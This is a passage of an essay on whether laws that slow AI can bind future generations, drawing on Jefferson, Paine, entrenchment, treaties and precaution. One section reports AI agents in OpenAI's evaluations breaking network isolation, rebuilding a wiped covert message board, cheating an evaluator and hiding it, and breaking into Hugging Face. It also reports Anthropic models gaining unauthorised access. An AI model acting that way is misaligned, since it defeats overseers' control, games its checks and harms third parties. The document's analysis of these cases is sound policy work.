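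The same method gives a longer term today, because adults live longer. In a rich country, it takes roughly 35 years for half of them to die. That is much too long for a law that sets the pace of AI. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it grows nearly 400-fold in five years. Almost all the voters who approved the law would still be alive then, and it could already be out of date for them. If most of them changed their minds, they would have much the same complaint against the law as their grandchildren would.

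Jefferson thought that later generations' power to repeal a law was no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation stop majorities from getting their way. A waiting period for frontier companies could outlive its support in the same way. Companies slightly behind the frontier, which the law does not slow, would have a strong incentive to lobby for keeping it.

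In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison replied that the living own the earth only in its natural state. The dead also left them improvements, and whoever enjoys those improvements takes on obligations. For example, a nation that borrows money to repel an invasion may fairly leave part of the debt to its grandchildren, who would also have suffered from the conquest. Madison's condition was that later generations should not owe more than they received.

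A defender of pacing can argue that people in 2050 who are alive because a rule prevented a catastrophe in 2030 have benefited greatly, and may owe it to others to keep paying the inspectors. But somebody has to compare the benefit with the burden, and the people of 2050 will know more about both than the rule's drafters do.

Madison also warned that if laws lapsed on a known date, property rights would lapse with them and lose value as the date approached. He expected people who wanted the old rules back to fight those who wanted new ones. A compute cap with a known end date could cause similar disruption, as companies stockpiled chips to use once it expired.

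He relied instead on *tacit assent*, the idea that others may take people to accept a law if they live under it without objecting. Without some such idea, he argued, even majority rule would not bind a person who came of age after its adoption, and no law would bind her until she expressly agreed to it. He still wanted Congress to proclaim Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

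Silence is evidence of assent only if an objection could change something. Paine makes this his main point against the politician Edmund Burke in *The Rights of Man*. Burke had cited declarations from the revolution of 1688, in which the English Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine accepted that an old law can bind the living, because they consent to it by not repealing it. But they cannot consent in this way to a clause that nobody may repeal, and he called the attempt at "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of tyrannies. Paine's test is therefore looser than Jefferson's, since he accepts a law without an end date as long as the living can repeal it.

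*A Fruitful Partnership* (The Catholic Thing, 2008) quotes Burke's best answer, that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn because its purposes take many generations to achieve. On this view the living are like trustees, who may not gamble with their heirs' estate. That is a good reason for caution with a technology that might kill everyone. But trustees have to hand over the estate when the heirs come of age, and the permanent pacing authority would never hand over its control.

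France came close to making Paine's view law. Article 28 of the National Convention's *Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen*, which accompanied the constitution of 1793, reads in part, "One generation cannot subject to its law the future generations." Paine and Condorcet had probably drafted an almost identical sentence that January in *Plan of a Declaration*. French voters approved the constitution, but the government suspended it because of the war and replaced it in 1795, so Article 28 can be cited as an argument but not as a precedent.

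### Whether a legislature can bind the next one

American courts reached a rule close to Paine's in a dispute over a county seat. In 1846 Ohio's legislature offered to make the town of Canfield the permanent seat of a new county if its citizens pledged $5,000 and donated land. The citizens gave the land and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature passed an act to move the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed, and they did. Canfield's citizens argued that Ohio had broken a contract.

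They lost. The Supreme Court said in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) that each legislature has the same power over public matters as its predecessors, "neither more nor less", because it must be able to respond to changing circumstances. The Court added that even if there was a contract, Ohio had kept it by placing the county seat in Canfield intending it to stay there, and the state was free to change its mind 30 years later.

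A state can still bind itself by some contracts, such as the charter of a privately endowed college. This could matter for AI if a government promised a company twenty years without compute limits in return for a new data centre. Under *Newton*, the promise would probably not stop a later legislature from passing a safety law, since a state cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. The company might still claim compensation.

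Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts should drop the rule against binding successors. Suppose Congress passes a waiting-period law with a clause requiring a two-thirds majority of each house to repeal either the law or the clause itself. The clause covers itself so that a later Congress cannot avoid the requirement by repealing the clause first. Under *Newton*, a simple majority could repeal both anyway, but Posner and Vermeule would let the clause stand, subject to any other constitutional limits.

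One of their reasons applies directly to pacing. Entrenchment lets a government make promises that others can believe. China might agree to slow its laboratories only if it trusted Congress not to repeal the American law the following year, and a two-thirds rule would make repeal less likely.

They also reject the claim that entrenchment makes legislatures unequal. If every legislature may entrench its laws, they argue, all have the same formal power. Earlier legislatures have an advantage even without entrenchment, because later ones inherit the results of earlier choices. They see a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a set date, as the mirror image of an entrenching clause, since it too controls what happens under a later legislature.

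The two clauses do differ, because a later majority can pass a lapsed law again but cannot repeal an entrenched one. Posner and Vermeule reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that a later majority is entitled to legislate as it wishes. It does, but the legislature that passed the entrenched law relied on the same entitlement when it claimed authority for its own majority.

Laws can become hard to remove even without a clause that protects them from repeal. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish this *functional* entrenchment from the formal kind. A pacing agency would soon have staff, contractors and regulated companies that had planned around its rules, and all of them would resist its abolition. But rapid growth can become entrenched too, because once hospitals and banks depend on AI systems, a later legislature will find it painful to switch the systems off.

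### Ulysses and the voters of 2040

Defenders of long-lasting rules often compare a nation to Ulysses. Before his ship reached the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2009) traces the comparison between personal and political self-binding back to Spinoza. On this view, voters who now see the danger of AI clearly should bind later voters, because the profits of faster AI may tempt them.

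Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a constitution can rest on consent if it pre-empts the consent of later generations. His answer, as Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, doesn't depend on anyone becoming irrational. A group can't decide anything until it has settled how to decide, so founders who fix a procedure give their successors a power they would otherwise lack. This is a good argument for a stable method of choosing the pace of AI, but not for a fixed pace, since a parliament can keep the same voting rules for two centuries and still change the speed limit every year.

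Kis also sets out Waldron's (1998) objections to such self-binding in *Precommitment and Disagreement*. One is that public hysteria passes quickly, so a delaying procedure that leaves the majority in charge is enough protection. To guard against repealing a pacing law in their excitement over a new model, legislators could hold two votes six months apart.

Waldron's next objection is that Ulysses was one man, first clear-headed and then bewitched, whereas earlier and later citizens may disagree in good faith. Voters in 2040 who want faster progress may have learned how to contain powerful systems. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The answer isn't obvious with AI, because the people who set the rule during a frightening race may be the ones with clouded judgement.

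Finally, the crew had a precise order, while judges who apply a constitution have to interpret abstract principles. An authority ordered to keep AI growth "safe" would have to decide what counts as safe, and it would then be setting the policy itself.

Kis accepts these differences but thinks they prove less than Waldron supposes. Elected representatives also use their own judgement and sometimes disagree with most citizens, so the same objections would count against parliaments. He argues that perfectly rational people may bind themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. For the same reason, a legislature could give independent assessors some protection from political pressure. But in his model, whoever grants the power must keep adequate control over whoever receives it. The permanent pacing authority would escape that control,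 so even a theory that allows self-binding does not justify it. It would also lack the time limit that Ulysses had, since he expected to be free again once the ship had passed the island.

### How existing treaties handle time

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. It required the members to meet at the end of that period and decide by majority whether to extend it for a further fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A member may still leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

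The 1995 decision is a warning to drafters of an AI treaty that a single vote can make a fixed-term treaty permanent. States without nuclear weapons had accepted the original treaty partly because the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. While the treaty had an end date, these states could threaten not to renew it, and they gave up that leverage when they removed the date.

The ban on mining in Antarctica is harder to undo. States agreed to it in a 1991 protocol, which took effect in 1998 and has no end date, though people often say that it expires in 2048. Until 2048, the states with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can change the protocol only by unanimous agreement. From then on, any of them can call a review conference, where changes need a majority of members, including three-quarters of the states that had voting rights in 1991. A change then takes effect only when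 three-quarters of the voting states have ratified it, including every state in the 1991 group. Members also cannot lift the mining ban until binding rules for mining are in force. If a change adopted by the conference has not taken effect within three years, any member can leave by giving two years' notice.

People in 2048 may be frustrated by how hard the Antarctic mining ban is to change, but the minerals will still be under the ice. Some losses from delaying AI would be permanent, because a medicine that arrives ten years late does nothing for patients who died waiting. A compute treaty that was equally hard to change would therefore need a stronger justification than the Antarctic ban does.

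Governments have also used a temporary agreement to learn what a permanent one should contain. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these came into force four years after that. Forethought says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

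### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Legislators can also try to bind the future to less regulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters feared that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal funds. Two of them negotiated a five-year version, but that compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate struck the ban from the bill almost unanimously.

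Any later Congress could have repealed the ban, so it formally passed Paine's test at the national level. But state legislatures could not have repealed it. Most states elect their lower house every two years, so their voters would have chosen five houses in a row with little power to regulate AI, whatever happened in the meantime.

A ban of this kind would have done little lasting harm if AI had barely changed in those ten years. But if developers had built something irreversible in the seventh year, the states would have regained their power to regulate too late to use it. So anyone who objects to binding the people of 2035 to a slow pace should object equally to binding them to an unregulated one.

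### Whether building binds successors more than delay does

Supporters of pacing can use Jefferson's principle against the sceptic. They can argue that if it is wrong to bind later generations, building superintelligence is the worst offence, because a later legislature can end a delay but may be unable to undo what an earlier generation built.

Jefferson's principle covers more than the orders one generation gives another, since the holder of a usufruct may not use up the property. The sceptic might answer that building is not ruling, and that a generation that floods a valley to make a reservoir gives its grandchildren no orders. But the grandchildren have still lost the valley, whether or not any law mentions them, so the principle applies to the reservoir too.

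Forethought argues that people could also use very advanced AI to make commitments that bind indefinitely. Paine joked that the Parliament of 1688 might as well have voted itself eternal life. Until now, entrenched laws have outlived their makers only while living officials were willing to enforce them. Posner and Vermeule mention the treaties that united Scotland and Ireland with England. According to the jurist A. V. Dicey, Parliament overrode parts of those treaties in the nineteenth century. If AI systems enforced their founders' instructions without ever deviating, later generations could not escape those instructions by refusing to enforce them. Forethought therefore recommends delaying decisions that could lock in civilisation's course.

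This counter-argument is strong, but it covers only steps that people cannot reverse. A company that makes its translation software 10% better does not bind later generations. The argument therefore supports limits on particular dangerous steps more directly than limits on the whole rate of growth. To justify limiting the rate, a supporter must also argue that fast growth would lead developers to take such a step before anyone noticed.

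It also justifies only a limited delay. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a wait of any length would reveal whether later people want superintelligence, and the chance that they do is 90%. If they want it, they lose 1 unit for each year of waiting. If they don't, they lose 100 units by having it forced on them. Building now has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, and waiting N years has an expected loss of 0.9 × N units. Waiting is therefore better for delays of up to 11 years, even though later people will very probably want superintelligence. If the loss from unwanted superintelligence is 1,000 units, the limit rises to 111 years.

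No finite harm justifies waiting forever. If a supporter says the harm is infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would rule out building, and the wait would never end. The example also assumes that people learn something while they wait.

Delay loses its advantage if nobody can end the delay. A body with unamendable power over AI growth would bind later generations as firmly as the machine it was meant to prevent, so its defenders can't appeal to the value of keeping options open. Even a delay that people may legally end can become hard to end, because unused progress builds up under a compute cap and makes the cap riskier to lift each year.

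### When the successors are machines

In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) counts AI systems among the descendants whom people should hesitate to control. He was answering Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted the world to slow down until researchers could build AI with stable and desirable goals. Hanson sees their worry as a familiar conflict between generations. Human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and values have changed faster with it, so people increasingly live alongside younger, stronger generations whose values they dislike. He calls people who would hold back growth until they can control their descendants' values "value totalitarians". They would need every team to cooperate, or the first successful team to stop all the others. Hanson is wary of that concentration of power, but he concedes that their approach deserves consideration.

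In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, Hanson argues that AIs would literally be our descendants. He writes that culture now shapes human behaviour more than anything else does, and that developers are giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, which those systems will tend to pass on.

Much of this depends on the word "descendant". A forum user who reposted Hanson's comment points out that people can call a computer virus their child without owing it a child's freedom. Developers also can't avoid shaping an AI's values, since building one that doesn't care about people shapes them as much as building one that does.

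A rule that only delays the creation of AI systems also differs from brainwashing a child. Parents who wait five years to have a child aren't imposing rules on the child during those years, because the child doesn't exist yet. But if AI systems with interests of their own came to exist, a cap might limit how far they could improve themselves. They could then ask, as Paine did, who gave the legislators of 2027 the right to bind them.

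Some utilitarians reach a conclusion like Hanson's without appealing to ancestry. They point out that everyone now alive will die and many of their values will die with them, yet nobody calls their replacement by the next generation a catastrophe. It isn't obvious to these utilitarians that replacement by AIs would be much worse, as long as the AIs had preferences and well-being that matter morally. So anyone who slows AI for humanity's sake has to say whether they mean the species or the people alive today, some of whom would be harmed by the delay.

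Their critics reply that people share genes, upbringing and most of their values with their grandchildren, and might share almost nothing with an AI. The utilitarians answer that developers train AI on human writing, so the systems they build may resemble us more than an arbitrary machine would. This is partly a factual question, which more time for research would help to answer. The comparison with ordinary turnover also leaves out that the old generation normally lives out its life alongside the new one, rather than being killed to make room.

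People who hope to build a superintelligence that does what they intend have a different answer to Hanson. A careful builder, they say, would use the system to end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process in which people can go on changing their minds. Fixing today's morals for ever would be as bad as if the Romans had fixed theirs. This is the right aim, but later generations would have to trust that the builder had acted in good faith, because the system would already be running by the time they could check. The comparison with the Romans is also an argument against fixing the pace of AI for ever.

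The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go much further and let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided they reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. On this view, such systems could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, who would otherwise miss almost all of the future's possible value. Before any handover, people should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, test them on low-stakes decisions, and make sure the systems don't want to lock in their present values.

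That last condition protects the AIs' freedom to change their minds, but not people's freedom to take power back. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which citizens also let others decide. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and a ruler nobody can remove binds people just as firmly when that ruler is wise. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, and that humans could keep control of the resources near Earth.

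One suggested route to the handover is to give AI systems political rights, but this would make it hard to say which later majority may repeal a pacing law. If 80 billion AI systems voted alongside 8 billion people, humans would cast one vote in eleven. A company that wanted the law repealed could run more copies of a sympathetic model, while a cap on copies in the law would affect who could vote on repealing it. This is Whelan's boundary problem again, with the added difficulty that voters could create more voters.

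Bentham's Bulldog asks mainly whether to hand over decisions, not when, and worries about short-term measures that could prevent the handover from ever happening. That view is compatible with a delay to test the systems, but not with a permanent human veto over AI growth.

### Later generations in the three test cases

The waiting-period law can bind later citizens for as long as they keep it. It satisfies Paine and *Newton* because any later majority can repeal it, and Madison would count later citizens' silence as assent. Jefferson would still want an expiry date, because an agency and the companies that benefit from the law could keep it in force after most voters had turned against it. The law would be much harder to defend if legislators required a two-thirds majority for repeal.

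The compute treaty might last for decades, so it could bind people who were children when their governments signed it. The argument from irreversible building applies best to this treaty, because it aims to prevent superintelligence itself. Its supporters can also follow Madison in arguing that later generations should share the burden of averting a danger they were spared. But nobody yet knows how to tell when superintelligence has become safe, whereas Ulysses' crew could see when their ship had passed the island. If the United States or China could block the treaty's end, the cap might continue long after most members thought the danger was over. Members would need regular occasions to reconsider the treaty and a workable way to leave it. Their officials should also consider what happened in 1995 before voting to give up those occasions.

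The permanent pacing authority could not bind later generations by right. Paine's objection applies to it, since people cannot consent to a rule by leaving it in place if they are unable to remove it. Madison's defence of inherited burdens does not justify it either, because later people would have to keep bearing the burden even after it outweighed the benefit. If the founders used AI systems to enforce its decisions, the authority might also survive the refusal of living officials to cooperate, which has ended every earlier attempt to rule for ever.

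## Check what the duty to prevent harm adds

Defenders of pacing answer the sceptic by pointing out that consent, votes and the freedom of later generations are worth little to people who are dead. At their most persuasive, they argue, without claiming a right to rule anyone, that a few companies are exposing everyone else to a risk of catastrophe, that governments may restrain these companies as they restrain other dangerous businesses, and that slowing them down is milder than shutting them down.

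### Whether a risk justifies coercion

John Stuart Mill's classic *harm principle*, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. AI laboratories have so far harmed few people in the way that supporters of pacing fear, so it matters whether the principle also covers risk. Mill thought it did. He wrote that conduct leaves the "province of liberty" when it brings "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to others. For example, he thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, even though drunkenness alone should not be punished.

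The word "definite" is hard to apply to superintelligence because nobody has experience of it, whereas people know from experience what drunk policemen do. Mill also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, since almost anything a free person does might make some crime easier. A paper on more efficient training and a new power station both make a dangerous model easier to build. In another of Mill's examples, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may not shout it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. By that test, publishing a better algorithm is usually like printing the article.

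*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) argues that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm, though philosophers disagree about this. Defenders of pacing don't need to win that dispute, because preventing a harm means acting before it happens. But they do need to say which risks count, since a rule against every risk would forbid driving. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all gain from having roads. A patient whose cure depends on AI may gain in the same way, but a farmer who faces the same risk of extinction and gets little from AI has a strong complaint.

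Mill added that harm to others does not always justify interference. Someone who wins a job harms the other applicants, but that harm gives nobody the right to stop her. So defenders of pacing machine intelligence need a reason beyond harm for the state to interfere.

### Wellman's samaritan account

Christopher Wellman (1996) supplies such a reason in *Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy*. If a stranger is dying and the only way to get him to hospital is to take somebody else's car, you may take it without asking. The owner's right gives way because the stranger is in serious peril and the owner loses little. Wellman thinks states may coerce people for the same reason. Life without a state would be violent and insecure for everyone, and a state can prevent this only by making nearly everyone in its territory follow the same rules. Rescuing the others justifies coercing any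 one person, whether or not she has consented.

The account fits pacing well in that no laboratory can make its rivals wait, so the rescue works only if someone compels all of them. Laboratories also have less reason to complain than the car's owner, who did nothing to cause the emergency. A university team with 20 AI chips is much more like the owner, and a government that restricts it needs to show that it can't rescue people without doing so.

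Wellman's conditions also limit what the rescuer may do. You may not take the car if an ambulance is already at the door, and you have to bring it back. A government that could remove the danger through better security and audits would have no samaritan ground for slowing anyone down. The burden must be reasonable for everyone who bears it, including patients waiting for a medicine.

A. John Simmons objects in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005, written with Wellman) that duties of rescue apply to occasional emergencies, whereas a state makes demands every day. If he is right, a duty of rescue can justify delaying machine intelligence for some months more easily than halting it for several decades.

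### Coercion without a duty to obey

Wellman's 1996 argument is about what a state may do to people, and does not settle whether they have a duty to obey it. Robert Ladenson had already separated these two questions in *In Defense of a Hobbesian Conception of Law* (1980). He thinks a government's right to rule justifies its use of force but does not imply a duty to obey.

Arthur Applbaum argues in *Legitimacy Without the Duty to Obey* (2010) that a legitimate authority can change people's legal position, making them liable to enforcement even if they have no moral duty to comply. A company that ignored a legitimate waiting period might do nothing immoral, but it would have no grounds to complain if inspectors switched off its chips. On this view, a government must be legitimate before it can create such liabilities, so danger alone would not give it that power.

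Raz denies that a right to coerce amounts to authority. He argues that if he locked up people with a dangerous disease to protect the public, he might be justified, but he would have no more authority over them than over mad dogs. The sceptic can therefore accept Ladenson's right to coerce and still deny that anyone has authority over the pace of AI.

The dispute is partly about words, but it would matter to regulators because many pacing schemes depend on companies' own records of how they use their chips. A company with no duty to obey has no reason to keep those records honestly except the fear of being caught, and simple logging is poor at detecting determined cheating.

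More than one party can also have permission to stop a danger, and that permission alone doesn't give any of them the authority to settle which projects are dangerous. Any guest may take the drunk driver's keys, and by the same reasoning Washington and Beijing might each feel entitled to disable the other's data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which AI advances slowly because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and rates the risk of war in that world as high.

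### From a smelter to the climate

International law gives states a duty to prevent harm across borders, and the leading case on that duty was about the rate of a smelter's emissions. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter, at Trail in British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. The United States and Canada referred the dispute to a tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

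The tribunal then capped the sulphur that the smelter could release each hour. The cap ranged from zero to 11 tons, depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. During the growing season, if the wind was unfavourable and a recorder down the valley detected too much gas for 40 minutes, the smelter had to cut its output by four tons an hour or, if turbulence was bad, shut down.

This is a good precedent for defenders of pacing, because an international body limited the rate of an activity to prevent harm. But both countries had agreed to the tribunal, and scientists had measured the effects of the emissions for years. The tribunal also did not try to remove every risk. It cited a Swiss case in which one canton demanded an end to all danger from a neighbour's shooting range, and the federal court ruled that this went too far.

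Later courts extended the duty from proven injuries to risks. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm can arise before any harm has occurred. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of the law. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state that uses all the means reasonably available to it fulfils the duty even if the harm still occurs. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state must do.

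The Court broke due diligence into elements. The right-hand column below shows what each would probably require if the same standard applied to frontier AI.

| What due diligence requires | What it would mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Rules for public and private operators, with monitoring and enforcement | A law on dangerous training or research, and inspectors who check it |
| An active search for scientific information | Independent tests of models, including those that companies use only internally |
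| More effort from states with greater capabilities | Most from the United States and China |
| Precaution where science is uncertain | Some action before anyone has proved the danger |
| An assessment of risks before a dangerous activity begins | A risk assessment before a large training run |
| Notice to other states and consultation in good faith | Warning other governments of a serious incident |

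None of these elements is a rule on pace, though a state might need such a rule to meet its obligations. The Court also held that states must cooperate by making good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, but it did not hold that they must conclude treaties. Under that standard, a government could negotiate honestly and still reject a compute cap, but it would be in breach if it refused even to discuss AI risks with other states.

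The duty binds each state within its own jurisdiction. American officials would have to control American laboratories, and Chinese officials would have to control Chinese ones. If every state did this, AI might advance more slowly everywhere, but no institution would gain power over the rest of the world.

### Applying the no-harm rule to AI

The Court was ruling on the environment, and no international court has applied its reasoning to an AI laboratory. The underlying principle covers more than pollution, since the Court traces it partly to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. Harm from AI also crosses borders easily, as Chesterman (2021) warned in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, an article on AI and international law.

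In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the most direct attempt to derive a duty to regulate AI. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction when the harm may be irreversible. They then treat this principle as part of the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. Since human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, the state has to regulate them.

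The second step is useful in practice because there may be no court with jurisdiction over a general claim about precaution, whereas several international bodies already hear human rights complaints. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on precaution when it ruled against Romania for failing to properly assess an industrial risk and inform the public. A similar ruling on AI would give people a right to have their government study the danger, but not necessarily a right to have it slow the companies down.

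The first step is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues cite a 1998 trade ruling that found precaution had no authoritative formulation yet outside environmental law. They also think it logical to make developers prove their systems safe before putting them on the market, because developers have most of the information. But the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in a 2010 case about pulp mills. A safety test required only before marketing would also miss models that a company uses only internally.

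Even if both steps succeed, they establish a duty to regulate, which a government might fulfil without a pacing rule.

Another possibility is compensation after the event. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that researchers have neglected remedies for AI harms that cross borders, and outlines a global system of compensation and accountability. Such a system could deter a company from causing a billion dollars of damage. It is much weaker against extinction, because no one would be left to sue, so defenders of pacing want governments to act beforehand.

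### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Economists use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign them reliable probabilities. Expected values are then of little help. One alternative is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of fast progress is extinction and the worst outcome of slow progress is some lost years of growth, maximin favours slow progress however unlikely extinction is.

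The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection to strong forms of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that they can forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each may lead to disaster. If AI development slows, a pandemic might kill people whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved, or an authoritarian state might take the lead. The worst outcome of pacing is then also terrible, so maximin no longer gives a clear answer.

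But Sunstein supported precaution in some cases. He proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, he accepts a large margin of safety and asks for less evidence that the harm is likely, although regulators should still choose the cheapest effective measure. Druzin and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation who rely on him tend to omit this principle.

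Two philosophers have tried to specify when precaution avoids the paralysis. Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, limits maximin to cases in which people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. AI meets the first condition, but the second fails for a person with a fatal disease, who cares a great deal about what faster research might bring. Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, requires consistency, meaning that the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. A 60-day wait easily passes this test. A world authority that nobody can remove might fail it, because permanent tyranny is also a catastrophe.

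Other critics would postpone regulation. John McGinnis, one of the writers whom Druzin and colleagues answer, argued that AI's benefits were certain while experts did not agree that it threatened human existence, so regulators should wait until they knew more. Waiting is sensible if signs of the danger would appear early enough for regulators to respond. In climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said that "the proof, we fear, will kill us" if small island states waited for it to be conclusive.

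### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the findings of a scientific panel on AI set up by the UN General Assembly. The panel found that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of both companies' systems without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had built, and they built another within days of evaluations restarting.

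METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. This counts against the idea that they wanted power, but a system that breaks into other people's computers to improve its score could still do great damage.

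Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, though he also says his own has had similar, less severe incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The rate is low, about one per 35,000 transcripts, but companies run a great many evaluations.

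The detail most relevant to pace is that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. If developers need about two months to understand what their agents are doing, and a stronger generation arrives sooner, they will always be investigating the previous one. A sceptic can reply that a less drastic remedy is to isolate the agents better and read the logs sooner. The incident is strong evidence that governments should require both, but weaker evidence for slowing the growth of capability itself, unless better isolation also fails. The UN panel considers that a real possibility, and warned that people's success in stopping this incident does not guarantee that they could control more capable systems.

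### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Many people who know AI well put the chance of catastrophe far above what governments accept from other industries. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. More recently, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its safety methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) adds that he judges current models low-risk.

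Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster needs a record of similar events or a tested theory, and neither exists for extinction by AI, so in their view the figures are guesses that only look precise. Other forecasters give much lower figures. In a tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, people with a proven record of short-term prediction gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. But the first group had also given AI only about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. They may therefore underrate AI even if they are well calibrated on subjects such as elections.

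The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because with eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. No government would license a chemical plant with that expected death toll. Under the International Court of Justice's standard, a state would fall short of due diligence if it disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks". The July incident and the surveys are surely such indications.

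They don't show that states have a duty as strict as the one on climate. The Court called that standard stringent because an international body of scientists had established the danger beyond dispute, and AI has no comparable consensus. The evidence supports a firm duty to investigate, test and prepare. Whether it supports a duty to slow down depends on how much of the risk a slower pace would remove, which surveys seldom cover. If developers are as likely to lose control of superintelligence after ten years of work as after five, a 10% risk is no reason to take the extra five years.

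### How much power a danger supplies

If the evidence is good enough and slower growth of machine intelligence would make people safer, a government would have a duty to prevent harm. Would that duty also give it the power to set the pace?

International law supports only a limited version of this step. Due diligence requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, so its obligations depend partly on the powers it already has. It may have to create new powers at home, because the Court expects states to legislate where necessary, but the duty doesn't enlarge its jurisdiction abroad. A government that has done all it lawfully can about a foreign laboratory has fulfilled its duty, even if the laboratory carries on.

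When a danger justifies a power, it also limits that power, as when a guest takes a drunk driver's keys. A government may slow AI work that adds to the danger, and work that inspectors can't distinguish from such work. But if a developer could show that a model was harmless, the government would have no ground for slowing it, so the danger doesn't justify limiting the overall rate of capability growth.

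Time limits follow in the same way. The Trail tribunal's order applied for as long as conditions in the valley stayed the same. The tribunal set a trial of at least two growing seasons, after which the limits could change or lapse, and it looked forward to scientists finding ways to remove the gas. It wrote that an "unchangeable" regime would clearly not be just to everyone concerned. The tribunal had much better evidence of harm than anyone has about superintelligence, and it still refused to make the smelter's limits permanent.

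Defenders of pacing could reply that a drunk driver visibly sobers up, but nobody can tell when the danger from AI has passed. This is a reason to be slow to lift a restriction, and perhaps to make developers show that a new method of control works. There must still be some evidence that would end the restriction, because if no result could satisfy the officials, their power would no longer depend on the danger.

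### If the danger never ends

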